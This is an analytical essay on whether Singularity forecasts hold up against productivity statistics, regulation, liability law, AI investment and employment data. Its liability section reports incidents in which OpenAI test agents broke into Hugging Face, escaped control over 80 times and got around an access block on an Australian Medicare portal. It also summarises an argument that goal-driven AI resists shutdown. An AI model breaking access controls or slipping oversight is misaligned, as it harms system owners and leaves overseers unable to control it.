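American productivity has recently grown faster. The Stanford economist Erik Brynjolfsson estimated that it rose about 2.7% in 2025, nearly double its average of 1.4% a year over the previous decade (Fortune, 2026). He argued that the country was nearing the end of a phase in which companies invest in AI before they benefit from it. In the first quarter of 2026, productivity outside farming was 2.9% higher than a year earlier, according to *Nonfarm Labor Productivity Growth* (2026) by the fund manager GSFM.

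Weak hiring explains much of both figures. Employers added 181,000 jobs in 2025, down from 1.46 million in 2024, while output kept growing. With about 160 million people on American payrolls, the hiring slowdown alone adds roughly 0.8 percentage points to productivity growth. CSIS's *America’s Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data* compares the situation with 2009, when firms produced more per worker mainly because they employed fewer people. In the boom of the late 1990s, by contrast, output growth rose to about 5% a year from a norm of 3%.

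Brynjolfsson could answer that AI might be the reason firms need fewer people, but the totals cannot show whether it is. GSFM adds that much of the recent growth is spending on data centres, which counts as output but employs few workers. That would raise measured productivity even if nobody had yet found a use for the AI.

Economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco try to remove one such distortion by adjusting for how intensively firms use their existing staff and machines. On their measure, labour productivity in the last quarter of 2025 was only 0.2% higher than a year earlier, according to the Slovenian newspaper Delo's *Rast produktivnosti zaradi UI ne bo dosegla ravni računalniške revolucije*. The same article gives 1.8% for the ordinary measure in that quarter, well below Brynjolfsson's figure for the year. Such estimates change as statisticians revise the data, and a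 gap this wide is a good reason not to rely heavily on any of them. In August 2026, JP Morgan still thought that broad productivity gains "remain elusive", according to The Indian Express' *AI’s trillion-dollar bet*.

### Why weak totals do not rule out a jump

The figures are therefore evidence against the claim that AI has already transformed the economy. They are much weaker evidence about the next ten years, because automation can have a small effect until it is almost complete.

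Suppose that every product requires a fixed mixture of tasks, that machines do the automated ones at almost no cost, and that displaced workers move to the remaining tasks. If machines do half the tasks, twice as many people are available for each of the others, and output doubles. If machines do 90%, output is ten times its level without automation. Suppose also that automation advances at a steady 2.5 percentage points a year, so it takes forty years to complete.

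| Year | Share of tasks automated | Output (start = 1) | Growth rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 1 | 2.5% |
| 10 | 25% | 1.3 | 3.3% |
| 20 | 50% | 2 | 5% |
| 30 | 75% | 4 | 10% |
| 35 | 87.5% | 8 | 20% |
| 38 | 95% | 20 | 50% |

Growth does not pass Nordhaus's threshold of 20% until year 35. For the first twenty years, an observer would see a healthy economy with no sign of a singularity, even though machines had taken over half of all tasks. Nordhaus makes the same point with aircraft, where productivity doubles when an airline goes from two pilots per plane to one but becomes infinite when it goes from one to none.

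In this example, the jump to 20% growth requires machines to take over seven-eighths of all tasks, including the hardest to automate. If automation stopped for good at 75%, output would end up four times as high and growth from this source would stop. Forecasters who expect an explosion have to explain why the last quarter of tasks will be as easy to automate as the first three quarters. Most answer that superintelligent machines will find a way, which is a claim about AI research that economic statistics can't help settle.

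## Liability, regulation and legal status

The law reserves some tasks for people, however capable machines become. Doctors have to sign prescriptions, and until recently every car on a public road needed a licensed driver. Critics say that Singularity forecasters overlook such rules, though Kurzweil wrote about regulation in 2005 and again in 2024, and both times judged it too weak to matter much.

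### What the forecasters say about law

In a 2005 chapter replying to critics, Kurzweil responds to a warning from Leon Fuerth, a former national security adviser to Vice President Al Gore, that most Americans would not sit still while an elite uploaded itself into cyberspace. Kurzweil answered that regulation had had "no measurable effect" on the trends in his book, and that little short of a worldwide totalitarian state would stop them. He also said that people with enhanced minds would win any debate about enhancement because they would argue better. That argument does not apply to the first debates, which legislators will hold before anyone has an enhanced mind.

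His main example was stem cells. He claimed that US government restrictions on funding for embryonic cell research had only sped up work on alternatives, such as turning skin cells into other types of cell. He was right about the science. In 2006 Japanese researchers turned mouse skin cells into cells that behave much like embryonic ones. Nearly twenty years later, though, treatments made from such cells were only beginning to reach patients outside trials. Doctors still had to wait for evidence that the treatments worked, even though researchers had found a way around the funding restrictions.

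In 2005, TechNewsWorld quoted Kurzweil himself as urging America to "streamline the regulatory process" because the Food and Drug Administration was slowing the development of new drugs. A reply on Edge, evidently also his, argued that medical rules slow innovation as a whole, whereas antivirus software keeps up with new viruses because no regulator holds it back. These complaints are consistent with the trends in his book only if those trends don't depend on medicine. A Singularity in which people merge with machines does depend on it, although the price of computing doesn't.

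The 2024 book is no more specific. In an extract, *A.I. can radically lengthen your lifespan, says futurist Ray Kurzweil. Here’s how*, Kurzweil (2024) expects computer simulations of the body to produce some safety data in hours by the end of the 2020s, where clinical trials need years. He foresees "political uncertainty and bureaucratic resistance" but thinks the technology will be adopted in the end. He doesn't estimate how long the resistance will last, which a forecast with dates needs. In Econlib's *Ray Kurzweil on how AI will transform energy, manufacturing and medicine* (2024), the commentator replied that none of it will happen unless the FDA backs off substantially, and thought past experience gave little reason to expect that.

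*AI 2027* gives government a larger role, mostly as a partner in the AI race. Officials join executives on a committee that oversees the leading laboratory, and Congress issues subpoenas after a leak. In the ending where the race continues, governments create special economic zones so that robots can build factories without the usual permits. Courts and insurers hardly appear. The scenario assumes, as Vinge did, that a country afraid of falling behind will remove its own rules.

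Some sympathetic readers wanted more legal controls. *Review of The Singularity is Near by Ray Kurzweil* proposed regulating AI and developing law-abiding machines to help find and eliminate machines that are not. The idea comes from Kurzweil's own plan for defending against engineered diseases. The proposal works only if the law-abiding machines are at least as capable as the machines they target.

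### Driverless cars

Driverless cars offer a fair test of how much law delays a technology, because companies made dated predictions and some governments gave permission early.

| Who predicted it | Prediction | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Sergey Brin of Google, 2012 | Ordinary people would use driverless cars within five years | Waymo, Google's sister company, opened driverless rides to the public in Phoenix in October 2020 |
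| Elon Musk, 2016 | A Tesla would drive itself from Los Angeles to New York by the end of 2017 | Tesla never gave the demonstration |
| Elon Musk, 2019 | More than a million Tesla robotaxis in 2020 | Tesla began a small service in Austin in June 2025, with an employee in each car |

Brin spoke at the ceremony where California's governor signed a law allowing tests of self-driving cars. Nevada had passed such a law the year before, and Arizona's governor opened the state's roads to testing in 2015 with very few conditions. Waymo still needed another five years to offer the public driverless rides in Phoenix because its cars weren't ready, not because of Arizona's rules.

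Permits mattered more once self-driving cars worked. In March 2022, Waymo began carrying its own employees around San Francisco without a driver. In August 2023, 17 months later, California's utilities commission let it charge the public for such rides at all hours. Some countries have been much slower. Britain passed its Automated Vehicles Act in 2024 and plans to bring it fully into force in the second half of 2027, ten years after the date Brin's prediction implied.

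Regulators can also take one company's cars off the road without stopping the technology. In October 2023 another car knocked a woman into the path of a car run by Cruise, Waymo's main rival. The Cruise car hit her and dragged her about 20 feet. California suspended Cruise's permits three weeks later, partly because the company had not been open about the dragging. General Motors, Cruise's owner, stopped funding the service in December 2024, while Waymo kept expanding.

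Courts have had more trouble deciding who is to blame. After an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, prosecutors found no basis for charging the company, and the backup driver later pleaded guilty to endangerment. In August 2025 a Miami jury held Tesla 33% responsible for a fatal crash in which the driver had been relying on its Autopilot system, and ordered the company to pay about $243 million. In both cases, someone in the car should have been watching the road. A driverless car has no such person, so when police in San Bruno, California, stopped a Waymo for an illegal U-turn in September 2025, they had nobody to ticket. A state law that took effect in July 2026 lets officers send the manufacturer a notice instead.

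The predictions in the table failed mainly because the engineering took longer than expected. The law added a year or two in places that wanted self-driving cars. Brin's forecast would still have been far too early if corrected only for legal delay.

### Life extension and clinical trials

Medicine is the harder case for Kurzweil, because a company must prove that a treatment is safe and effective before it can sell it. The Biotechnology Innovation Organization, an American trade group, measured how long this takes in *Clinical Development Success Rates and Contributing Factors 2011–2020* (2021). From the first human trial to approval, the average drug took 10.5 years:

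- **Phase 1**, which mainly checks safety in a small group, took 2.3 years.
- **Phase 2**, which looks for signs that the drug works, took 3.6 years.
- **Phase 3**, which compares it with existing treatment or a placebo in many patients, took 3.3 years.
- **The regulator's review** took 1.3 years.

Only 7.9% of drugs that entered phase 1 trials were eventually approved. If the FDA had decided every application on the day it arrived, the average time from phase 1 to approval would have fallen only to 9.2 years. The law requires the trials, but their length depends largely on how soon patients get better or worse.

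Kurzweil expects the most diligent and informed people to reach "longevity escape velocity" by around 2030, meaning that medicine will add more than a year to their remaining life expectancy every year. At the average pace, a drug that entered phase 1 at the end of 2026 would reach the market in mid-2037. The treatments he needs for 2030 should therefore be in late trials already, and they would have to slow ageing rather than treat a single disease. Testing for that is slow. American researchers have planned a trial of metformin, a cheap diabetes drug, that would follow 3,000 people aged 65 to 79 for six years. The FDA was open to the idea in 2015, but the researchers then spent a decade looking for money, because no company profits much from a drug without a patent.

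He proposes replacing patients with simulations. This would save years if the simulations were accurate, but researchers would have to show that by comparing the predictions with results from real patients. They can use earlier trials to do this for familiar kinds of drug, but no such trials exist for a robot the size of a blood cell.

Kurzweil expects medical nanorobots in the 2030s and thinks people will largely overcome disease and ageing by the end of that decade. In 2005 he wrote that nanorobots would routinely be in our blood in the 2020s, keeping us healthy and improving our minds, so his forecast slipped by ten years between 2005 and 2024. *Machines of Loving Grace* notes that he also missed a prediction from 2009, that technology would be able to give him the body of a forty-year-old by 2024, the year he turned 76. Regulators did not cause either failure, because nobody had a working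 treatment to submit to them.

Brain implants give some idea of the pace once a device exists. The BrainGate research group put its first implant into a paralysed patient in 2004. Neuralink, Elon Musk's company, implanted its first in January 2024, after the FDA had turned down an earlier request to begin human trials. If a brain nanorobot entered its first patient in 2032 and took as long as an average drug to reach the market, it would go on sale in 2042 or 2043. That would be before 2045, Kurzweil's date for the Singularity, but too late for the routine use he expects in the 2030s.

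Governments can act faster when they want to. The United States authorised the first Covid-19 vaccine in December 2020, eleven months after Chinese scientists published the virus's genome. However, the vaccine trials finished quickly because so many people were catching the disease, and trials of ageing treatments could not be shortened in this way. Rich patients may not wait for approval. In 2025 Montana passed a law that lets licensed clinics sell drugs that have completed only phase 1 trials. Kurzweil's "most diligent and informed people" could buy drugs there, but nobody would yet have shown that those drugs work.

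### Who pays when an agent does damage

Critics also argue that the law isn't ready for machines that act on their own. Nobody can sue or imprison an AI agent, so a court has to hold a person or company responsible. Two incidents in 2026 have started to test how courts will do this.

In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face didn't sue. Its chief executive said it lacked the time and resources for a legal fight and asked OpenAI for $100 million worth of computing instead, according to Playtech's *OpenAI este dată în judecată după atacul asupra Hugging Face*. The first lawsuit came from Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a non-profit that acknowledges it was not a victim. It wants a court to order OpenAI to stop its technology from entering other people's computers without permission.

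LASST's suit against OpenAI faces two problems, standing and intent. Under California's unfair competition law, private parties can sue only if they have lost money or property. The state's supreme court ruled in 2023 that an organisation may qualify if it diverted staff time to fight the practice in question, so LASST might have standing. The computer-crime statute on which LASST relies covers people who "knowingly" enter a system without permission, and OpenAI says it did not mean its agents to do so. Atkins (2026), in *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says*, reports that LASST says OpenAI knew its agents were running amok and failed to rein them in. OpenAI says the suit has no merit.

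California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, filed a stronger case on 16 November. He can sue without having lost anything. Other states have pressed OpenAI separately. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* describes a coalition of 15 states that demanded answers from the company, and the Alabama Attorney General (2026) issued a subpoena in August.

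California Attorney General Bonta's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* argues that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in an environment it knew, or should have known, was flawed. It alleges that in the preceding weeks OpenAI "ignored or missed" signs that agents had escaped. This wording leaves open whether OpenAI knew about the signs or was merely careless. Bonta doesn't need to settle that, because his two claims, unfair competition and public nuisance, don't depend on proving that OpenAI meant any harm.

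A public nuisance is something that harms a whole community, such as a polluted river. California is using its 1872 nuisance statute against autonomous software. This counts against the view that existing law does not cover AI agents, though no court has yet ruled on the case.

International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* reports that the state wants $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. OpenAI told the attorney general that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. If 80 of those incidents each counted as one violation by each of the two named defendants, the penalty would be $400,000, which is trivial for OpenAI. But courts can count differently: in 2022 a California appeal court upheld $302 million against Johnson & Johnson, under consumer laws including the one California is using here, because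 it counted each piece of misleading marketing material separately. The state also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged misconduct and to change how it tests its models. Unlike a fine, a court order about testing could directly slow OpenAI's research.

*California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that OpenAI's spokesman said the suit singled the company out over a problem every major laboratory has identified. This is a weak legal defence, though it may persuade the public, because American courts have held since a 1932 case about tugboats without radios that a whole industry can be careless.

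### The Medicare portal

The Australian incident did less damage but exposed a clearer gap in the law, because so little was lost that there is hardly anything to claim damages for. On 18 June an OpenAI agent researching public spending on medicines was blocked from some information on a statistics portal of Medicare, the national health insurance scheme, and got around the block. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that the agent reached aggregate statistics and internal file names, and that OpenAI found no sign of access to patient records.

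OpenAI says it learned of the breach in August. It told the Australian government on 10 September, twelve weeks after the breach occurred. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) quotes Prime Minister Anthony Albanese as deeply disappointed by the delay, but no law had set a deadline for notification. Reuters' *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both told the Australian parliament that notification was at their discretion and that they would welcome a law requiring it.

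Albanese has promised one, along with a regulator that can impose large penalties, in a bill he plans to introduce in 2027. The headline of HeadTopics' *Australia to impose criminal penalties on AI companies after Medicare data hack* goes further than its text, since officials are still considering options for criminal law. Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026) quotes the official recommendation, which is only to "consider" compulsory reporting. The government published 18 recommendations but not the findings behind them, so outsiders can't judge whether the recommendations fit what went wrong.

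One option is an offence of "failure to prevent", which Britain introduced for bribery in 2010. Prosecutors don't have to show that anyone in charge wanted the bribe, and the company escapes conviction only if it had adequate procedures to prevent bribery. Applied to AI, the offence would remove the question of intent that troubles LASST. It would come too late for the Medicare case, and HeadTopics reports that OpenAI will probably face no penalty.

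### New statutes and promises

Both incidents involved work done inside a laboratory or on its behalf, whereas most AI law deals with products on sale. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member who now runs a research centre at Georgetown University, called this kind of event a "huge blind spot in AI policy" in *the Hugging Face hack was just a matter of time* (2026). The European Union's rules show the extent of this gap.

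The EU's revised product liability directive treats software, including AI, as a product. An injured person has to show that the product was defective and caused the harm, but not that the maker was careless. If the maker withholds evidence, or the technology is too complex for the victim to explain, a court can presume some of what the victim would otherwise have to prove. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write this into national law. Only individuals can claim, and only for products already on the market, so a company attacked by an unreleased model, as Hugging Face was, could not claim under the directive.

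In 2022 the European Commission proposed a second law, an AI liability directive, to help with negligence claims. It would have made it easier to get evidence from AI companies and to link their fault to the damage. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. Victims who can't use the product liability rules must therefore rely on the ordinary law of each member state.

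The EU AI Act is designed to prevent harm. Its strictest duties apply to "high-risk" uses such as recruitment, credit scoring and medical devices, and most were due to take effect in August 2026. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amending law had postponed them to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The Act largely exempts research and testing before a product goes on sale.

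American states have gone further in regulating the laboratories themselves. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish their safety plans and report critical incidents within 15 days. It lists four kinds of critical incident, and a break-in that injures nobody fits at most one of them, which covers a model deceiving its own developer. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, requires reports within 72 hours and sets penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The shorter deadline would not have given Australia an earlier warning, because the reports go to the state of New York.

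Under the White House accord of 29 September 2026, six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, promised internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee on safety. President Trump called the accord "morally binding", NDTV Profit reported, but no one can enforce it in court. It may still have legal effects. Bonta's suit alleges that OpenAI's public assurances about safety were misleading statements to consumers, and a prosecutor could make the same claim about a broken promise under the accord.

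### Legal personhood

Some lawyers would make the machine legally liable. A legal person is anything that can own property, make contracts and appear in court under its own name, and companies have had this status for centuries. In 2017 the European Parliament suggested that the most sophisticated robots might one day become "electronic persons" responsible for the damage they cause. More than 150 experts objected in an open letter, and the European Commission didn't adopt the idea. Their practical objection was that manufacturers would escape liability. For example, if the agents that attacked Hugging Face had been legal persons without assets, OpenAI could have argued that Hugging Face should sue the agents, which would have had no money to pay damages.

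In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024), Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein argue that an AI system with goals of its own has little reason to cooperate with people who can switch it off at will. If it could own property and enforce contracts, they say, it would gain more from trade than from conflict. Their argument concerns systems with stable, long-term goals and assumes that courts could still enforce a contract against a machine much more intelligent than the judges.

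Idaho in 2022 and Utah in 2024 passed laws denying legal personhood to AI, and a bill introduced in Ohio in 2025 would also bar AI systems from marrying or running a company. Such laws may be hard to enforce. The legal scholar Shawn Bayern has argued that existing American company law would let someone set up a firm with no human members and bind it to follow a program's decisions.

In *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, Kurzweil predicted a growing discussion of machines' legal rights by 2029, and that discussion is already under way. In later forecasts, he expects people to back up their minds by the mid-2040s and calls it a philosophical question whether a mind restored after death is the same person. He doesn't address the legal problem, which is that probate courts would need an answer within weeks to decide whether the heirs or the restored mind owns the house. Existing law would favour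 the heirs, since death ends a person's ownership. These questions don't delay the research, because an AI system can work for its owner without having any rights.

### Forecast dates and legal dates

| Date | What forecasters expect | What happens in law |
|---|---|---|
| 9 December 2026 | – | EU product liability rules apply to software |
| 1 January 2027 | – | New York's RAISE Act takes effect |
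| 2027 | Superintelligence (*AI 2027*) | Australia's AI bill goes to parliament |
| 2 December 2027 | – | EU high-risk duties, stand-alone systems |
| 2 August 2028 | – | EU high-risk duties, AI built into products |
| 2029 | Human-level AI (Kurzweil) | – |
| About 2030 | Longevity escape velocity (Kurzweil); superintelligence (Patel) | – |
| 2030s | Medical nanorobots (Kurzweil) | Average drug entering trials in late 2026 wins approval in 2037 |
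| 2045 | Singularity (Kurzweil) | – |

If *AI 2027* is right, the main European duties will begin around the time superintelligence arrives or just after. On Kurzweil's schedule, legislators are early, because every statute in the table takes effect before his first date. The blank spaces after 2028 are not evidence of neglect, because parliaments rarely fix dates more than a few years ahead and can act quickly after an accident, as California did with Cruise.

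The dates are also weak evidence of whether law will delay the developments forecast. None of the AI statutes in the table requires a company to get permission before it trains a more capable model. They require reports, plans and compensation, which cost money but leave the research schedule to the company. Licensing requirements, by contrast, measurably delay drug sales and driverless taxi services in California. If governments began to license the training of large models, law could also delay the developments predicted in forecasts like *AI 2027*. For now, that risk applies mainly to Kurzweil's forecast, because his Singularity depends on medical products that need licences.

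## Investment, jobs and household income

A shortage of money could slow AI research before any licensing law does, because each larger model requires buying more chips. Critics say that forecasters assume funding will always be available and offer little to households that would lose their wages. In 2009 Martin Ford, an American writer on automation, connected these complaints by arguing that lost wages would eventually cut off the investment on which the Singularity depends.

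### How fast spending is growing

Ben Cottier and colleagues estimated in *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (2024) that the cost of training the most expensive models had multiplied by about 2.4 each year since 2016. If that trend continued, training one such model would cost more than $1 billion by 2027.

Data centres cost far more. Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft spent about $410 billion on capital investment in 2025. After the first quarter of 2026, they planned to spend about $725 billion that year, a rise of 77%. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) put the plans at $720–740 billion by late October. Microsoft had cut its figure by $5 billion, only because outside suppliers were delivering capacity late.

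If this spending grew 77% a year, it would pass $4 trillion in 2029. The table compares it with world output, which was $118 trillion in 2025 according to Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers*. The International Monetary Fund (IMF) expects world output to grow 3.1% in 2026 and 3.4% in 2027, according to The Irish Times' *International Monetary Fund warns of AI-driven market correction in global economy* (2026). The table also uses 3.4% for later years and ignores inflation.

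| Year | Four companies' spending | World output | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | $0.7 trillion | $122 trillion | 0.6% |
| 2027 | $1.3 trillion | $126 trillion | 1.0% |
| 2028 | $2.3 trillion | $130 trillion | 1.7% |
| 2029 | $4.0 trillion | $135 trillion | 3.0% |
| 2031 | $12.6 trillion | $144 trillion | 8.8% |
| 2033 | $39.5 trillion | $154 trillion | 26% |

The 2029 figure is enormous but conceivable, since governments already spend about 2.5% of world output on their armed forces. The 2033 figure isn't conceivable, because total world investment, including houses, roads and factories, is only about a quarter of output. Growth at this rate therefore has to end within about seven years, but *AI 2027* and Patel's forecast for 2030 don't depend on it lasting that long.

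Kurzweil's forecast requires much less spending. He assumed that the world would spend $1 trillion a year on computing by the mid-2040s, which is about $1.7 trillion in today's money. On the current trend, four companies alone would spend more than that in 2028, well over a decade sooner than he expected, though some of their spending goes on buildings and power equipment.

Investors will probably refuse to fund this spending long before world output limits it. LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* puts the combined third-quarter revenue of seven large technology companies, including these four, at $645 billion, up 20.5% from a year earlier. At that growth rate, the seven would take in about $4.5 trillion a year by 2029. The four companies' spending, not counting staff pay, would then equal nearly nine-tenths of the combined revenue of all seven.

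The strain already shows in free cash flow, the money a business has left after capital spending. Amazon, Alphabet and Meta together had $36.4 billion left in the third quarter of 2025. A year later they were $45.2 billion short, according to Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*, which relays the Financial Times. LaC News24 reports that Bank of America expects the large data-centre operators to spend $1.16 trillion in 2027, about $163 billion more than they can cover themselves. That would be a rise of about 60%, or less if the bank counts more than four companies, so the bank already expects spending growth to slow.

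Shareholders have started to object. The four companies lost about $900 billion in market value in one day after reporting their third-quarter results, according to Business Standard's *AI capex boom* (2026). But Google's cloud revenue had more than doubled in a year, to $30.7 billion, and Amazon's had grown by 39%, to $46 billion. Google said customers wanted more data-centre capacity than it could supply. The companies are spending more than their income, but demand is already strong, so they are in a better position than if they were building for customers they didn't yet have.

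### What a flat budget would do to the dates

Progress could fall behind a forecast even if spending only stopped growing. Training computation and efficiency together grow twelvefold a year, and rising budgets account for a factor of about three. If budgets stayed flat, the combined growth would fall to about fourfold a year, and progress that now takes three years would take almost five and a half.

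This estimate is rough. Chips last for several years, so companies with flat budgets would still have more of them in use each year for a while, and progress would slow less at first. But researchers need computing power to find better algorithms, so the gains from algorithms might shrink too. Either way, a flat budget would delay a forecast such as Patel's by a few years. Self-improving AI could make up some of the loss if it got more out of the same chips.

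Kurzweil's date would slip by much only if a long slump also slowed the fall in the price of computing.

### Debt and circular deals

In October 2025 the IMF's chief economist said that companies were paying for the AI boom mainly with equity (money from owners) rather than loans, so a fall in share prices need not spread to the rest of the financial system. Realtid's *IMF* contrasts this with the much greater concern the fund expressed in a report a year later. The Business Times' *IMF cites AI slowdown, spiking yields as looming global market risks* reports that by then the large data-centre companies' share of new investment-grade bonds worldwide had risen to 10%, from less than 1% in 2024. The Bank of England had also warned in July 2026 about this borrowing and about investors who buy shares with borrowed money.

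*Global Financial Markets Face Rising Risks From AI, Bond Yields, and Cyberattacks* (Vamvakidis and Wu, 2026), the IMF's summary of its report, describes 14 "circular" deals made since 2023. Investors put in about $300 billion of equity, with another $650 billion of debt, and in exchange received promises of $1.4 trillion in future revenue. At one-hundredth of that scale, a chip maker might invest $3 billion in an AI company, which borrows $6.5 billion and promises to buy $14 billion of chips. The chip maker can then report strong future sales. If the AI company fails, the chip maker loses both its investment and its customer, and the lenders lose money too.

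Suppliers in other industries also lend to their customers, so circular deals are not necessarily unsound. But with $950 billion of financing for $1.4 trillion of purchases, at least $450 billion has to come from people who use AI or from another round of investors.

Realtid reports that Situational Awareness, a hedge fund founded by Leopold Aschenbrenner, had to sell holdings in July 2026 after losses on AI investments it had made with borrowed money. Because lenders want repayment on a fixed date, investors who borrow can go broke even if they are right about where AI is going.

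The IMF says a crash could follow if AI needs less investment than companies expect or produces smaller economic gains. If laboratories could build the same models with a tenth of the chips, lenders to data centres would lose money, but superintelligence would probably arrive sooner. Smaller gains would leave less revenue to pay for research, which would support the critics. A fall in AI share prices is therefore ambiguous evidence about timelines unless its cause is known.

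### What Anthropic's prospectus reveals

Anthropic's prospectus, published in October 2026 before it sold shares to the public, gave outsiders their first full look at a leading AI laboratory's accounts. Revenue rose from $386 million in 2024 to $4.6 billion in 2025 and $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026, according to Mint's *Anthropic made $33 billion in 9 months* and AI Central's *The AI Landscape* (2026). Anthropic also reported a net loss of $104 billion for those nine months, but about $94 billion of it was an accounting charge rather than spending, as Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026) explains. Anthropic had raised money with notes that investors could exchange for shares, and the charge arose because those notes became more valuable as the shares did.

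Anthropic's operating result is a better guide to whether the business is profitable. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, reports an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter and a loss of $567 million in the third. Over the two quarters, Anthropic roughly broke even while growing extremely fast.

In the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent $9.7 billion on computing to develop future models and $2.4 billion on computing to serve its customers, according to Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*. It spent about 15 cents on serving customers for each dollar of revenue. Existing models easily pay for themselves, but the race to build the next one uses up the money. A laboratory that stopped racing would be very profitable until its rivals' models overtook its own.

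Anthropic has committed to $900.9 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing, while many of its customers can cut their usage or leave with little or no notice. In June, customers had contracted for only about $10.8 billion of future work, Kahn reports. Anthropic's prospectus says that slower growth could leave the company short of cash and make a default more likely, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*.

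Anthropic's $901 billion in payments is spread over the years to 2045, so comparing it with $11 billion makes the company sound closer to ruin than it is. Observer puts the amount due in the year to September 2027 at $70.7 billion, and Mint says that about half of the total is due by the end of 2030. That leaves roughly $117 billion a year from October 2027 to the end of 2030. Anthropic's revenue was running at about $81 billion a year at the end of October, up from $71 billion a month earlier, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Share Price* (2026). Revenue would have to rise by about 45% just to cover the computing bill, which looks easy at its present growth rate but would be hard if customers started to leave.

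Anthropic also has a large reserve. Zvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* reports that the company had raised $141 billion by June and still had $131 billion. In November it sold about 1.1 billion new shares at $83 each, according to Anthropic (2026), and business partners bought another $26 billion worth privately. With the June balance, this comes to around $250 billion, more than half of what it owes suppliers by 2030. Investors supplied the money even though the Nasdaq share index had fallen by more than 11% since early October, according to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026). A critic who predicts that Anthropic will soon run out of money has to explain how it would spend all of this.

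OpenAI's finances are harder to judge because it hasn't published comparable accounts. Companies and reporters usually quote a run rate, which is a recent period's revenue scaled up to a full year. Run rates are unaudited and can mislead if the period was unusually good. In September 2026 Axios, citing unnamed sources, put OpenAI's run rate at nearly $70 billion. The next month another unnamed source told Reuters that it had reached $50 billion and would be $70 billion by the end of the year, according to The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026). The two reports differ by nearly $20 billion, so neither figure is a reliable basis for an argument.

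The Information reported in September 2025 that OpenAI expected to spend $115 billion more than it took in through 2029. That projection is out of date because both revenue and spending have grown so much. OpenAI still depends on outside money, and AI Central, relaying the Financial Times, says the company cut its latest fundraising target from $30 billion to about $20 billion.

Forecasters also reply that any given capability keeps getting cheaper. Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2025* found that the price of using a model as good as GPT-3.5 fell about 280-fold between November 2022 and October 2024. Falling prices help AI spread, and they mean that a financial crash would not put existing capabilities out of reach. They do less to reduce the cost of being first to reach a new level of capability. They can also hurt the companies that borrowed, because customers who can buy last year's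 model for almost nothing have less reason to pay for this year's.

### Kurzweil on work and inequality

Kurzweil often answers fears about jobs by pointing to the decline in farm work. In 1900 about 38% of Americans worked on farms, compared with about 2% today. A forecaster in 1900 could have predicted the loss of those jobs, but not the new ones that replaced them, such as designing websites. Kurzweil expects new kinds of work to appear again.

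Kurzweil's comparison with the decline of farm work fits badly with his own forecast. Farm workers and their children had a century to move into jobs that tractors couldn't do. If AI reaches human level in 2029, as he predicts, it will be able to do both the old jobs and most of the new ones, so the comparison will no longer support him.

His separate answer for people who can't find work is a universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone whether or not they work. At the TED conference in 2018, he predicted that the developed world would have one by the early 2030s and most of the world by the end of that decade. He thought people would live very well on it. In a 2024 interview with the Guardian he was more cautious, saying that the payments would begin in the 2030s but would not be adequate at first. No large rich country has a national scheme so far. The Marshall Islands has come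 closest to a universal basic income, paying each resident citizen about $200 a quarter since November 2025.

On the gap between rich and poor, he argues that only the rich can afford a new technology when it hardly works, and that it is almost free by the time it works well. His usual example, mobile phones, supports this, since most of the world's poor people now have access to one. But his argument is about what people can buy, and it doesn't address lost income. Cheap AI doesn't help someone who has lost their wages pay the rent, because better chips don't lower the price of land.

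Kurzweil's argument about falling prices does not address who should own the machines, and much of the gain from AI goes to a small number of owners. According to The Paypers, Anthropic's seven founders hold about 10% of the company, a stake worth roughly $150 billion at the price of the share sale. Mint reports that they have promised to give away 80% of their shares, though the pledges are not binding.

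### What the employment data show

The strongest evidence of harm so far concerns young workers. Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen use records from ADP, which runs payroll for millions of Americans. They sort occupations by how much of the work AI can do, then compare workers within the same firms, so that a bad year for a whole company isn't mistaken for an effect of AI. In their August 2026 update, employment of people aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers.

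The update's title also reports no widespread displacement. The 19% is a gap between groups, and growth in the other jobs can account for part of such a gap. In the first version of the study, which ran to July 2025, employment in exposed jobs fell by about 6% among young workers and rose by 6 to 9% among older workers. Firms seem to be hiring fewer beginners rather than dismissing experienced staff.

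For *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard surveyed 25,000 Danish workers in 11 occupations exposed to AI and linked their answers to official records of pay and hours. They found that using chatbots had made no measurable difference to either by the end of 2024, and they could rule out average effects larger than 1%.

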